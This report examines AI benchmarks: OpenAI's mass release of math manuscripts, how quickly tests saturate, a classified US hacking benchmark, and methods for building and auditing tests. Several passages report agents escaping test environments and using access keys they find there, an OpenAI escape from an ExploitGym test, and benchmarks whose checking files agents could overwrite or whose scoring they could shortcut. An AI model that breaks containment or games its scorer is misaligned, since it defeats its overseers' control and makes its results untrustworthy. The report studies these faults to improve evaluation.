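On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a much larger trial on open problems. It had posed about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. The claimed full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems posed.

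Mathematicians highly praised the best results. The most celebrated concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on the line at 1/2, in the middle of a strip from 0 to 1. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver along the edge of the strip. The model's proof excludes them everywhere above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that for a human this would be "an instant Fields Medal". The proof has a Lean version, and Leech and colleagues see little room for a mistranslation because the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function.

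Experts were less sure of the release as a whole. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

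A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues examined OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which came from the same model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the Lean code and the paper didn't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs.

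Opinions also differ on how useful the papers are. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is much more favourable. He knows of no direct practical uses for the results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas once they understood them.

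### Did the scores predict these results?

Tier 4 could not have predicted them, because Astra had nearly reached the top of the scale by early September. A model with a perfect score might solve hundreds of open problems or none.

The Erdős result was a better guide to how often a model would succeed. The 95% interval for 2 successes out of 68 is about 1% to 10%, which includes both the 6% rate for full solutions and the 9% rate that counts every group of results. But this is a loose prediction, and the agreement may be partly luck. OpenAI's model, which it began training on 28 August, was newer than the version of Astra that Adamczewski and Bloom tested, and the problems and budgets also differed. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement, which shows how much such rates depend on the problems and the effort.

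The scores did not predict how important the best results would be. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published in September, says that the pace of the model's progress surprised the company's own mathematicians, who presumably knew its benchmark scores. Small tests are bad at detecting rare successes. If a model can solve one in every thousand problems of the highest importance, a test with 68 of them would record no successes 93% of the time, while an attempt on 4,000 would produce about four. The Riemann result would have been even harder to predict from a test with a fixed limit on computing, because, according to OpenAI, it did not come from the standard procedure, which used an average of about three hours of computing per result.

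Outsiders can't yet establish the model's true success rate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't published the problems the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because some are so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond to questions about this. If the mathematicians are right, some of the 372 results may answer questions that suited the model, and the success rate would be a less reliable guide to its performance on problems that other people choose. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the roughly 3,600 failures, or by letting Epoch AI run the model on the 68 Erdős conjectures with the usual $300 limit.

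## Why are good benchmarks scarce and soon outgrown?

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to almost exhausted in fourteen months. Scores on CyberGym's level 1, which gives the agent a description of a known flaw to trigger, rose from low to high in about ten months. The CyberGym figures below come from depthfirst, and the first and last figures for Tier 4 come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

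| Benchmark | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, level 1 | June 2025 | 17.9% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| | April 2026 | 83.1% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| | Later | over 90%, as several companies claim |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% |
| | October 2025 | 13% |
| | Summer 2026 | 88% (Claude Fable 5, corrected problems) |
| | September 2026 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, corrected problems) |

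Correcting Tier 4 explains little of the rise in its scores. The highest score achievable in practice on the original set may have been as low as 62%, but dividing 5% by that gives only 8%. On CyberGym, better scaffolds may account for part of the increase.

Scores also move fastest in the middle of the scale. Under the item response formula, with items of equal difficulty and a = 1, a model has to gain 3.1 units of ability to go from 17.9% to 83.1%. A model 3.1 units weaker than the first would score about 1%, and one 3.1 units stronger than the second would score about 99%. If ability rises by 3.1 units every ten months, the test separates models poorly for ten months, well for the next ten, and then poorly again. Designers can lengthen the useful period by spreading the items over a wider range of difficulty, but this requires harder items, which are the most difficult to produce.

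Saturation is not new. Esposito and Zhang note that a model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests from 2019, in less than eighteen months. More recently, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

### What a compressed top can't show

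Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of them. A far better model could solve only one more. Nobody can use the test to tell whether progress at the top is speeding up or slowing down, or how far apart the two best models are.

The test is still useful for weaker models. If a new open-weight model scored 18% on CyberGym's level 1, its developer would know that it was about as good as the best model was in June 2025.

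Saturation also depends on which version of a test companies report. CyberGym has a harder level 0, but depthfirst says the industry still mostly publishes level 1 results. Companies may prefer level 1 because earlier scores exist for comparison, or because a high percentage looks better in an announcement. CyberGym's research group has since released CyberGym-E2E, with 920 tasks from 139 projects, in which an agent has to find a flaw, trigger it and write a patch. depthfirst says CyberGym-E2E still covers a limited range of programming languages and types of flaw.

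### Who can write the hardest items?

An item separates the best models only if its difficulty is close to their ability, so an outgrown item has to be replaced with a harder one. Esposito and Zhang assume that the lowest cost of producing an item rises more and more steeply with its difficulty. If each extra unit of difficulty doubled the cost, an item that cost $1,000 for one generation of models would cost $8,000 for a generation three units stronger.

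They give a plausible reason for the steep rise. Whoever writes a hard item must know the field deeply, establish the right answer, and understand how strong models fail. Few people can do all of this, and hiring thousands of less expert writers mostly produces more easy or medium items. Checking hard items requires the same kind of expert. Two experts might need 2,000 hours in total to re-solve Riemann-Bench's 25 problems, which at $100 an hour would cost $200,000, or $8,000 per problem.

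The direct evidence is weaker. Esposito and Zhang use pay records for more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. These people earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. Harder work pays better, but a premium of this size doesn't show that costs rise ever more steeply with difficulty. The professionals worked in law, medicine, engineering and finance, and mathematicians and hackers may be scarcer or more plentiful than they are.

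The argument applies best to items with a known answer. It applies less well to a test like FrontierMath Erdős, whose designers only have to choose the problems and check the formal statements, not write or solve the problems. But the supply of such problems is limited.

Models can also reduce the work of building benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote some of the triggering inputs for ExploitGym, and an AI-assisted review found errors in FrontierMath that people had missed. If models keep getting better at these tasks, the cost of a hard item may rise less steeply than Esposito and Zhang assume.

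### Building time and containment

Realistic hacking tests take a long time to build. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, its hardened company network, and a model solved it on first use. If the time horizon of the leading models doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it more than doubles during a five-month build. Designers therefore have to build for models much more capable than those they can test the network on, and risk making it too hard for any model to solve. AISI plans to run other companies' models on further tests, according to The Jakarta Post, and a test that is too easy for one developer's models may still distinguish between another's.

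A hacking test also has to keep the agent inside the test environment. David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, which tests its clients' defences by attacking their systems with AI agents, told Axios that models try to break out of their test environments and use any access keys they find there. OpenAI's agents escaped from an ExploitGym test in July 2026. A more realistic network, with more services and connections, presumably gives an agent more ways out, so the builders have to spend more to contain it.

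The contents of a hacking test are sensitive too. Proving that a math problem is solvable does no harm, but the best proof that a hacking item is solvable is a working exploit, which may help an attacker against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Designers can avoid this risk by using old flaws, but models are more likely to have seen those in training.

### Does secrecy make a test better?

Esposito and Zhang describe how a benchmark's validity changes from one period to the next:

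Bₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Bₜ + A

Bₜ is the test's current validity, δ is the share lost each period as models improve and items leak, and A is the validity designers add each period by renewing the test. If δ and A stay constant, validity settles at A/δ. A test that loses 40% a year and gains 20 units a year settles at 50 units. If publishing the items raised the loss to 80% a year, it would settle at 25.

These numbers are illustrative, and the equation has no term for the faults that outside readers find. FrontierMath kept most of its problems secret, and a large share of them were found to be faulty about eighteen months after its launch. If publication doubled the loss but outside corrections also doubled the gain, from 20 units to 40, validity would settle at 50 again. Whether secrecy helps depends on which effect is larger, and Esposito and Zhang don't estimate either.

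A benchmark's designers can keep its items private and still publish who wrote them, how reviewers checked them and how close the test is to saturation. Publishing these details gives away few answers and lets outsiders judge how much care went into the test. But it wouldn't have exposed FrontierMath's errors, since its designers had already described their review.

### Who pays, and who takes the test?

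A good benchmark helps many people who don't pay for it, including rival developers, regulators and customers. Suppose another $100,000 of checking would make a benchmark's scores worth $300,000 more to its users in total. If the builder receives only a fifth of that, or $60,000, it has no financial reason to pay for the checking. Esposito and Zhang conclude that private builders will invest too little. A company that spends the same money improving a model keeps much more of the value, because it can sell access to the model.

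Governments could make up the difference, but the US government spends little on testing. Its testing centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts on 68 Erdős conjectures with a single model cost over $220,000, more than 2% of CAISI's annual budget.

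AI developers can afford such costs and need good tests, so they often pay for the tests used on their own models. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and its access to most of the problems caused a dispute for this reason. Irregular, which Axios notes works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, needs developers' cooperation to test models before release. The Associated Press points out that the companies can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using the evaluator.

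A sponsor can influence the result without seeing any answers, by changing the mix of items. Suppose one model solves 70% of browser items and 30% of web-application items, and a second model does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 50%. If the sponsor persuades the designers to raise the share of browser items to 70%, the first model scores 58% and the second 42%, although every item is sound. Esposito and Zhang consider this kind of selection more common than openly changing the weights. They don't estimate how much it distorts real scores, and FrontierMath's held-out problems can't show this either, because they were meant to detect leaks, not a biased choice of subjects.

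The same conflict of interest may affect the auditors that six companies agreed to hire by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the auditors will monitor model safety while employed by the companies they monitor.

### The US government's classified benchmark

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, until 1 August to develop a classified process for benchmarking the hacking abilities of AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other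 officials.

The order does not require licensing. Developers may volunteer a covered model for government testing for up to 30 days before giving other "trusted partners" early access to it.

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline but wouldn't describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) explains that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The next day, sources told Axios that the framework covered only closed models and didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Scoop*, 2026). The order itself doesn't exclude open models, whose developers can't withdraw them once others have copies.

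Later reports added little detail. In late August the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then a coalition from the left and right was asking for its release. The preview had also largely left out open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). So the government claims to have met its deadline, but outsiders can't tell what the benchmark contains or whether it can distinguish between current models.

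There is a reasonable case for classification. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy should also slow contamination, provided developers don't see the items when the agencies test their models.

The main drawback is that few people can check the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch its mistakes. This is a serious worry, given the errors that FrontierMath's reviewers missed. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, because they have secure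 facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests publishing the threshold and keeping the test methods secret. Export controls have used published thresholds for decades, such as limits on the length of encryption keys. But anyone can count the bits in a key, whereas a developer who had never seen the test could not tell whether a model met a threshold of "60% on the classified test". A limit on the computing power used to build a model would be easier to apply, though computing power is only an indirect measure of hacking ability.

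The public is also getting less information from CAISI, which had published evaluations of models. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. But NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced a separate testing platform in July. The platform grades models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

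### Are public hacking tests useless?

Slater told Axios that Armadin's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by the last quarter of 2025 the company considered such tests "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells automated attack testing, so it benefits if customers distrust public scores. Its agents also had extra training and help from human experts. The Axios article includes no scores.

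The claim is too strong even if Armadin's account of its own agents is accurate. ExploitGym clearly separated models in 2026 and still left room for higher scores in September. If a company trains an agent to do well on a public test, the test can still be useful for comparing models that had no such training. Private tests such as Zero Energy also continued to separate some models.

Slater's other complaint, that existing tests cover only the fundamentals, is more convincing. He says new ones should measure longer attacks in realistic environments and how much effort those attacks take. Several companies were already building such tests. Irregular released one in late June that includes gaining higher privileges and reaching a restricted network, and Wiz and Vals AI have been developing others.

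The government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton has published a Cyber Weapon Index that follows an attack from first reconnaissance to control of a network. The company's report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), claims that a leading model can now carry out the whole sequence against a real network by itself, and urges the US to invest faster in AI for attack and defence. Booz Allen Hamilton sells this kind of work, so the claim needs independent confirmation. An addendum with newer models has already replaced some of the report's original rankings.

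## How could a good benchmark be built and checked?

Designers can prevent many of the faults that make scores hard to interpret, such as wrong answer keys, exposed flags and unstated budgets, but they can't stop models from becoming too good for a test to measure. The table lists the steps of a careful procedure in order.

| Step | Purpose | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Fix what a score is supposed to show | People treat the score as evidence of a much broader skill |
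| 2. List the sub-skills and sample them | Cover the whole skill | The parts that are easiest to test dominate the score |
| 3. Collect or write items | Get enough candidates to discard many of them | Leaked, guessable or repetitive items |
| 4. Prove that each item has a solution | Remove impossible items | Every model scores too low |
| 5. Test the scorer | Compare its verdicts with known ones | Wrong work passes, or correct work fails |
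| 6. Time people | Express difficulty in human terms | Readers can't tell how impressive a score is |
| 7. Run a pilot | Try the complete setup on several models | Shortcuts, crashes, and items that are all too easy or too hard |
| 8. Set budgets | Fix the money, time and attempts | A limit hides an ability or favours one model |
| 9. Hold some items out | Keep them from model developers | Contamination goes unnoticed |
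| 10. Publish the uncertainty | Show how much chance and faulty items matter | Readers mistake luck for skill |
| 11. Audit and version | Correct faults found after release | People compare scores from different versions |

### From a claim to a set of items

A testable claim about hacking skill names the task, the targets and the conditions. One example is that a setup can turn a known flaw in open-source software into a working exploit, with standard defences on, for less than $50. "This model is good at hacking" is too vague to test. If a team writes the claim down first, it can reject items that don't test it. Readers can also see that a high score won't show whether the model could have found the flaw.

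Listing the sub-skills helps a benchmark cover the whole skill and not just the parts that are easy to measure, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls content validity. The paper cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up, and none concerned evading human oversight or self-replication. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out that the hacking benchmarks they surveyed also have gaps, because they don't cover chaining exploits together or keeping control of computers after a break-in. AISI's ranges, which they didn't survey, do test chaining.

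The team then has to decide how many items each sub-skill gets, because otherwise the mix will reflect the contributors' interests. Of the 100 research-level mathematics questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, 36 involve algebraic geometry and only 3 involve number theory, so the total score is poor evidence of a model's ability in number theory.

The Leipzig organisers set careful rules for the questions. Each needed a unique answer that a reader couldn't realistically guess, even in several tries. Computation could not be the main difficulty. The solution could not rely on unpublished work, because a model might then fail only because it lacked a source. Many contributors would have preferred to use their current research. Excluding unpublished work makes failures easier to interpret, but it also makes it more likely that a model has seen the papers behind a question.

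To prove that a hacking item can be solved, the team needs a working reference exploit. For a mathematics problem, it needs a written solution, and preferably other specialists who reach the same answer without seeing that solution, as in Riemann-Bench. Writing out the solution can also expose errors in the problem. Several Leipzig contributors found mistakes in their own questions when they had to write solutions after submitting their answers.

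A benchmark item can have a reference solution and still be a poor item. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to turn complete exploits into scored tasks. The agent sometimes mistook an intermediate stage of the attack for the intended goal, or progress in the attack for success under the scorer's rules. Someone who understands the exploit should therefore confirm that the scorer checks for the outcome named in the claim.

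Items can also break after the team has checked them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which studies agents that operate ordinary software, traced seven recorded failures to broken tasks, some of which relied on search engines that no longer worked. It recommends replaying a sample of tasks before release, but a team with only 60 items can replay them all.

### Testing the scorer

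A team can test a scorer by giving it submissions whose correct verdict is already known. The table describes four such tests. Its mathematics examples come from a problem where the solver must find f(1). The function turns out to be f(x) = 5x + 5, so the answer is 10.

| Submission | Correct verdict | Exploit task | Mathematics problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fail | The agent stops without touching the target | A blank answer |
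| A known correct solution | Pass | The reference exploit, run on a fresh copy of the target | 10 |
| A plausible wrong solution | Fail | An input that crashes the program but gains no forbidden access | 5, from forgetting the constant term |
| A correct solution in an unusual form | Pass | An exploit that uses the intended flaw by a different route | 20/2 |

Well-known benchmarks have failed even these simple tests. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service, where an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow to be changed, and the agent should refuse and leave the database alone. The scorer checked that the database hadn't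 changed but not that the agent had refused. The agent that did nothing would have failed these tasks if the scorer had also required a correct explanation.

CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on web applications, accepted plausible but wrong solutions. For one kind of attack, its scorer looked for a particular command in the database's log but didn't check that the database had run it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated performance by 32.5%. Model judges make similar mistakes. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, an agent was asked for the total time of a walk followed by a drive. It answered 45 minutes plus 8, and the judge accepted this although the correct total was 63 minutes.

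Scorers can also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, and this fault can be more common than a wrong answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, as graded by one public testing system. Of the roughly 30 invalid questions, about 28 had grading faults, one had a wrong key and one was ambiguous. Designers can look for grading faults by collecting correct answers from many models and checking which ones the scorer rejects.

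Even a scorer that passes all four tests may be open to tampering. In SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, agents could overwrite the files that checked their work, and so could have scored 100% without completing any task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found 24 tasks in another benchmark, AutoLab, that exposed a shortcut to a high score. Several agents did the real work on such tasks anyway, but the paper argues that a benchmark shouldn't depend on agents doing so, which seems right because the next model may take the shortcut. In 19 of the 24 tasks, the agent could reach information meant to be hidden or exploit a weakness in the scoring process. The main repairs are to isolate the scorer's files, generate new secret inputs for every run, and clear everything left over from earlier attempts.

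### Pilot runs and budgets

Timing people gives the scores a human scale, but the team also needs a pilot to see how the test works with models. Zhu and colleagues advise investigating if agents keep failing easy items, because those items may be impossible, or if they succeed only on hard ones, because there may be a shortcut. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, agents succeeded at one type of attack every time. The designers found that agents could pass by contacting a server directly, when the test was meant to show that they had made the web application contact it. Success rates fell by 10% after they fixed this.

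Designers with results from many models can also search for faulty items statistically. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) looks for items on which stronger models do worse, a common sign of a wrong answer key. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. A pilot with three or four models produces too few results for this method, so it is more useful after release.

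A pilot should include the tools that models will have in the real test, because without them it could greatly underestimate a model. When the Leipzig organisers re-ran their questions in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of the 100 with a code interpreter. Without one, it solved only 68, because it used up its token budget on repeated web searches.

The team also has to decide how many attempts to allow. In September, nine model configurations each made one attempt at every Leipzig question and left four unsolved. Weaker models had already solved two of those four in May, with 20 attempts each. So one failed attempt, even by the strongest model, is weak evidence that a question is beyond current models.

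Repeated attempts on exploit tasks are expensive. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 cost an average of about $35 per item in ExploitGym's two-hour runs. At that price, three attempts at each of 60 items would cost about $6,200 for one model.

### Audits after release

Some faults will survive all these checks, but models can now help to find them cheaply. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that an automated audit of ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. Some made tasks impossible. Auditing 50 complex tasks with five models cost less than $15. In Leipzig, a language model flagged 16 possible errors, which led contributors to revise 12 questions and the organisers to remove 3. During later testing, contributors corrected another four answers, three of them to match GPT-5.5 Pro's.

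Experts still have to review what the models flag. The instructions in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) emphasise that an auditing model has to distinguish a faulty item from a fair one that an agent failed. This is hard when the item is near the limit of what the auditing model can do.

Audits can also miss faults or contain errors themselves. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an audit that removed 199 of the 7,017 items in an Arabic mathematics test but couldn't detect faults in items that all the selected models had answered correctly. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) examined a check meant to test whether scores changed when questions were reformatted. For two multiple-choice tests, none of the format changes altered the prompts that the official scorer used, so stable scores would have looked like evidence of a robust benchmark when they were not. Auditors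 can guard against this by planting a few known faults and confirming that the audit finds them.

After making corrections, the team should publish the items, the environment and the scorer together under a new version number, since a change to any of them can affect scores. For example, in *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers confirmed 668 items as they were, corrected 1,143 and set aside 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision. Anyone who compared an old model's original score with a new model's revised score would mistake the effect of the corrections for progress.

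### What two checklists found

Zhu and colleagues turned much of this advice into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its 43 checks cover whether success on a task requires the intended skill, whether the scorer detects success, and whether the designers report results properly. They applied the relevant checks to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with their tasks, seven with their scorers, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Nine gave no measure of statistical significance, and nine didn't report how a trivial agent performed.

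Some of the faults raised scores and others lowered them. KernelBench tests code for graphics processors by running it on random numbers, but it didn't vary how those numbers were arranged in memory. This let faulty code pass and overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied on live websites. When the sites changed, 13 of its 46 browser tasks broke, which lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 points.

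Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles, was the only one of the ten benchmarks to pass every check on both tasks and scoring. Yet Milner and colleagues later classed 31% of the flags that agents recovered from it as unsupported by an attack or by sound reasoning. A benchmark can evidently pass a good checklist and still give credit for the wrong thing. Reading the records of what agents did can reveal faults that a review of the design misses.

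The assessments also depend on judgement. An agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench. Zhu and colleagues use this as an example of a faulty task, but in their detailed assessment they pass τ-bench on all the task checks and count the fault against its scorer. The description of each fault is therefore more informative than the number of failed checks.

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues published a broader checklist in *BetterBench* (2024). They interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, and drew up 46 criteria covering a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. They graded 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each criterion and considered an average of 10 reasonably good. MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, scored lowest, at 5.5, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. Fourteen of the 24 reported no repeated runs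 or other estimate of uncertainty, and 17 lacked an easy way to reproduce their published results.

These grades mostly measure good practice in 2024. All the criteria have equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as reporting statistical significance. Reuel and colleagues admit that developers could raise their grades by meeting the easy criteria. They also didn't assess whether each test measures the skill it claims to, which would have required specialists, so MMLU's low grade isn't evidence that its questions are bad. Bean and colleagues later published a checklist for whether a test measures what it claims to.

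Reports on hacking tests are uneven too. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 18 sets of tasks that researchers had used to test hacking agents. The median set had only 15 tasks, so a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 25 points. Three sets were described so roughly that other researchers would struggle to reproduce them. The papers also had no shared definition of a sub-task, so their partial scores aren't comparable.

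Papers on newer benchmarks have begun to include self-assessments against these criteria. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and identifies the lack of a human baseline as the benchmark's main gap. This tells readers what is missing, though they still have to trust the designers' assessment.

### Two designs with 60 items each

Suppose one team is building a set of exploit tasks and another is writing mathematics problems that take a specialist about ten hours each. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

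| | Exploit tasks | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 150 recent flaws in open-source software | 90 new problems |
| Rejected at first review | 60, because the team couldn't reproduce the flaw | 15, because they were unclear or guessable |
| Search for a solution | One expert spends up to 20 hours on each of the remaining 90 | Two specialists each solve the remaining 75 without seeing the key |
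| Rejected after the search | 24, because the expert found no working exploit | 8, because the team couldn't settle a disagreement |
| Rejected after the pilot | 6, because agents found a shortcut | 7, because models guessed part of the solution |
| Final set | 60 | 60 |
| Double-checked | All 60, by a second expert who re-runs the exploit on a fresh copy | All 60, by the two specialists |
| Timed | 20, by two more experts each | All 60, during the specialists' solves |
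| Held out | 20 | 20 |
| Margin of error at a score of 50%, with three attempts per item | 9 points either way | 9 points either way |

Searching for solutions would take up to 1,800 expert hours for the exploit tasks and about 1,500 for the mathematics problems. At $100 an hour, that would cost up to $180,000 for the exploit tasks and about $150,000 for the mathematics problems.

A failed check is easier to diagnose in the math benchmark than in the hacking one. When a specialist's answer differs from the key, the mathematicians can compare the derivations and find the mistake. If 20 of the 75 problems produced a disagreement, for example, they might correct 12 and drop only 8. But the security team may have nothing to compare that would show whether an expert failed because the flaw is impossible to exploit or because the work needed another 20 hours.

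Dropping the 24 unproven flaws keeps impossible items out of the score, but it probably also removes the hardest solvable ones. The team could instead keep the unproven flaws in a separate set, much as the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did with their 689 uncertain items. The team would then know a flaw was exploitable if any model exploited it, but would learn little if every model failed. Choosing flaws with published exploits would avoid this problem but increase the risk of contamination.

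The 9-point margin depends on the assumptions that the model's chances on different items are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and that the items are independent. If the 60 exploit tasks came from only 30 programs, with two flaws in each, and the model was equally likely to exploit either flaw in a program, the margin would rise to 12 points. Under the assumptions in Miller's example, a 60-item test would reliably detect a difference between two models only if it was at least about 24 points with one attempt per item, or 14 points with ten.

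Holding out 20 of the 60 items gives limited protection against leaks. The difference between scores on those 20 and scores on the other 40 has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the team could miss a 10-point gain from leaked items. Splitting the items evenly would reduce the margin only to 19 points.

None of these margins accounts for faulty items. Zhu and colleagues suggest adjusting a score p to e + (1 − 2e)p, where e is the share of items with wrong keys. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a score of 60% becomes 58%. This assumes that wrong keys are equally common among the items a model passed and those it failed. In mathematics, wrong keys mostly cause correct answers to be marked wrong, and dividing the score by the practical ceiling of 90% gives 67% instead. A team that publishes an adjusted score therefore has to explain which errors its scorer tends to make.

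### Trade-offs that remain

Making a benchmark more realistic usually gives its builders less control over it. OSWorld's live websites were realistic, but they changed and broke the scoring. Frozen copies would have kept the test stable but become less like the real web over time. A team can replace the copies every year, but then each year's scores come from a different test.

Keeping a benchmark's items secret makes them less likely to end up in a model's training data, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check them for faults. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends both publishing items and keeping a private set. With that approach, outsiders can check only the published items, and only the private ones stay protected from contamination. Suppose a benchmark has 40 published items and 20 private ones. If outside readers found faults in 4 of the published items, they could reasonably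 expect about 2 of the private ones to be faulty too, but they couldn't tell which.

Harder items are harder to verify. Suppose a team keeps a problem only if two specialists solve it independently. If each specialist has a 90% chance of solving a sound, moderately difficult problem, the team keeps 81% of such problems. If the chance is 30% for a sound but very difficult problem, the team keeps only 9%. The rule protects the answer key but removes most of the items that would challenge the strongest models. Relaxing it would keep more of those items but also let in more errors. Strong models can eventually help by solving these items themselves, as GPT-5.5 Pro did when it exposed wrong answers in the Leipzig collection, but an item that the best models can solve is less useful for telling them apart.
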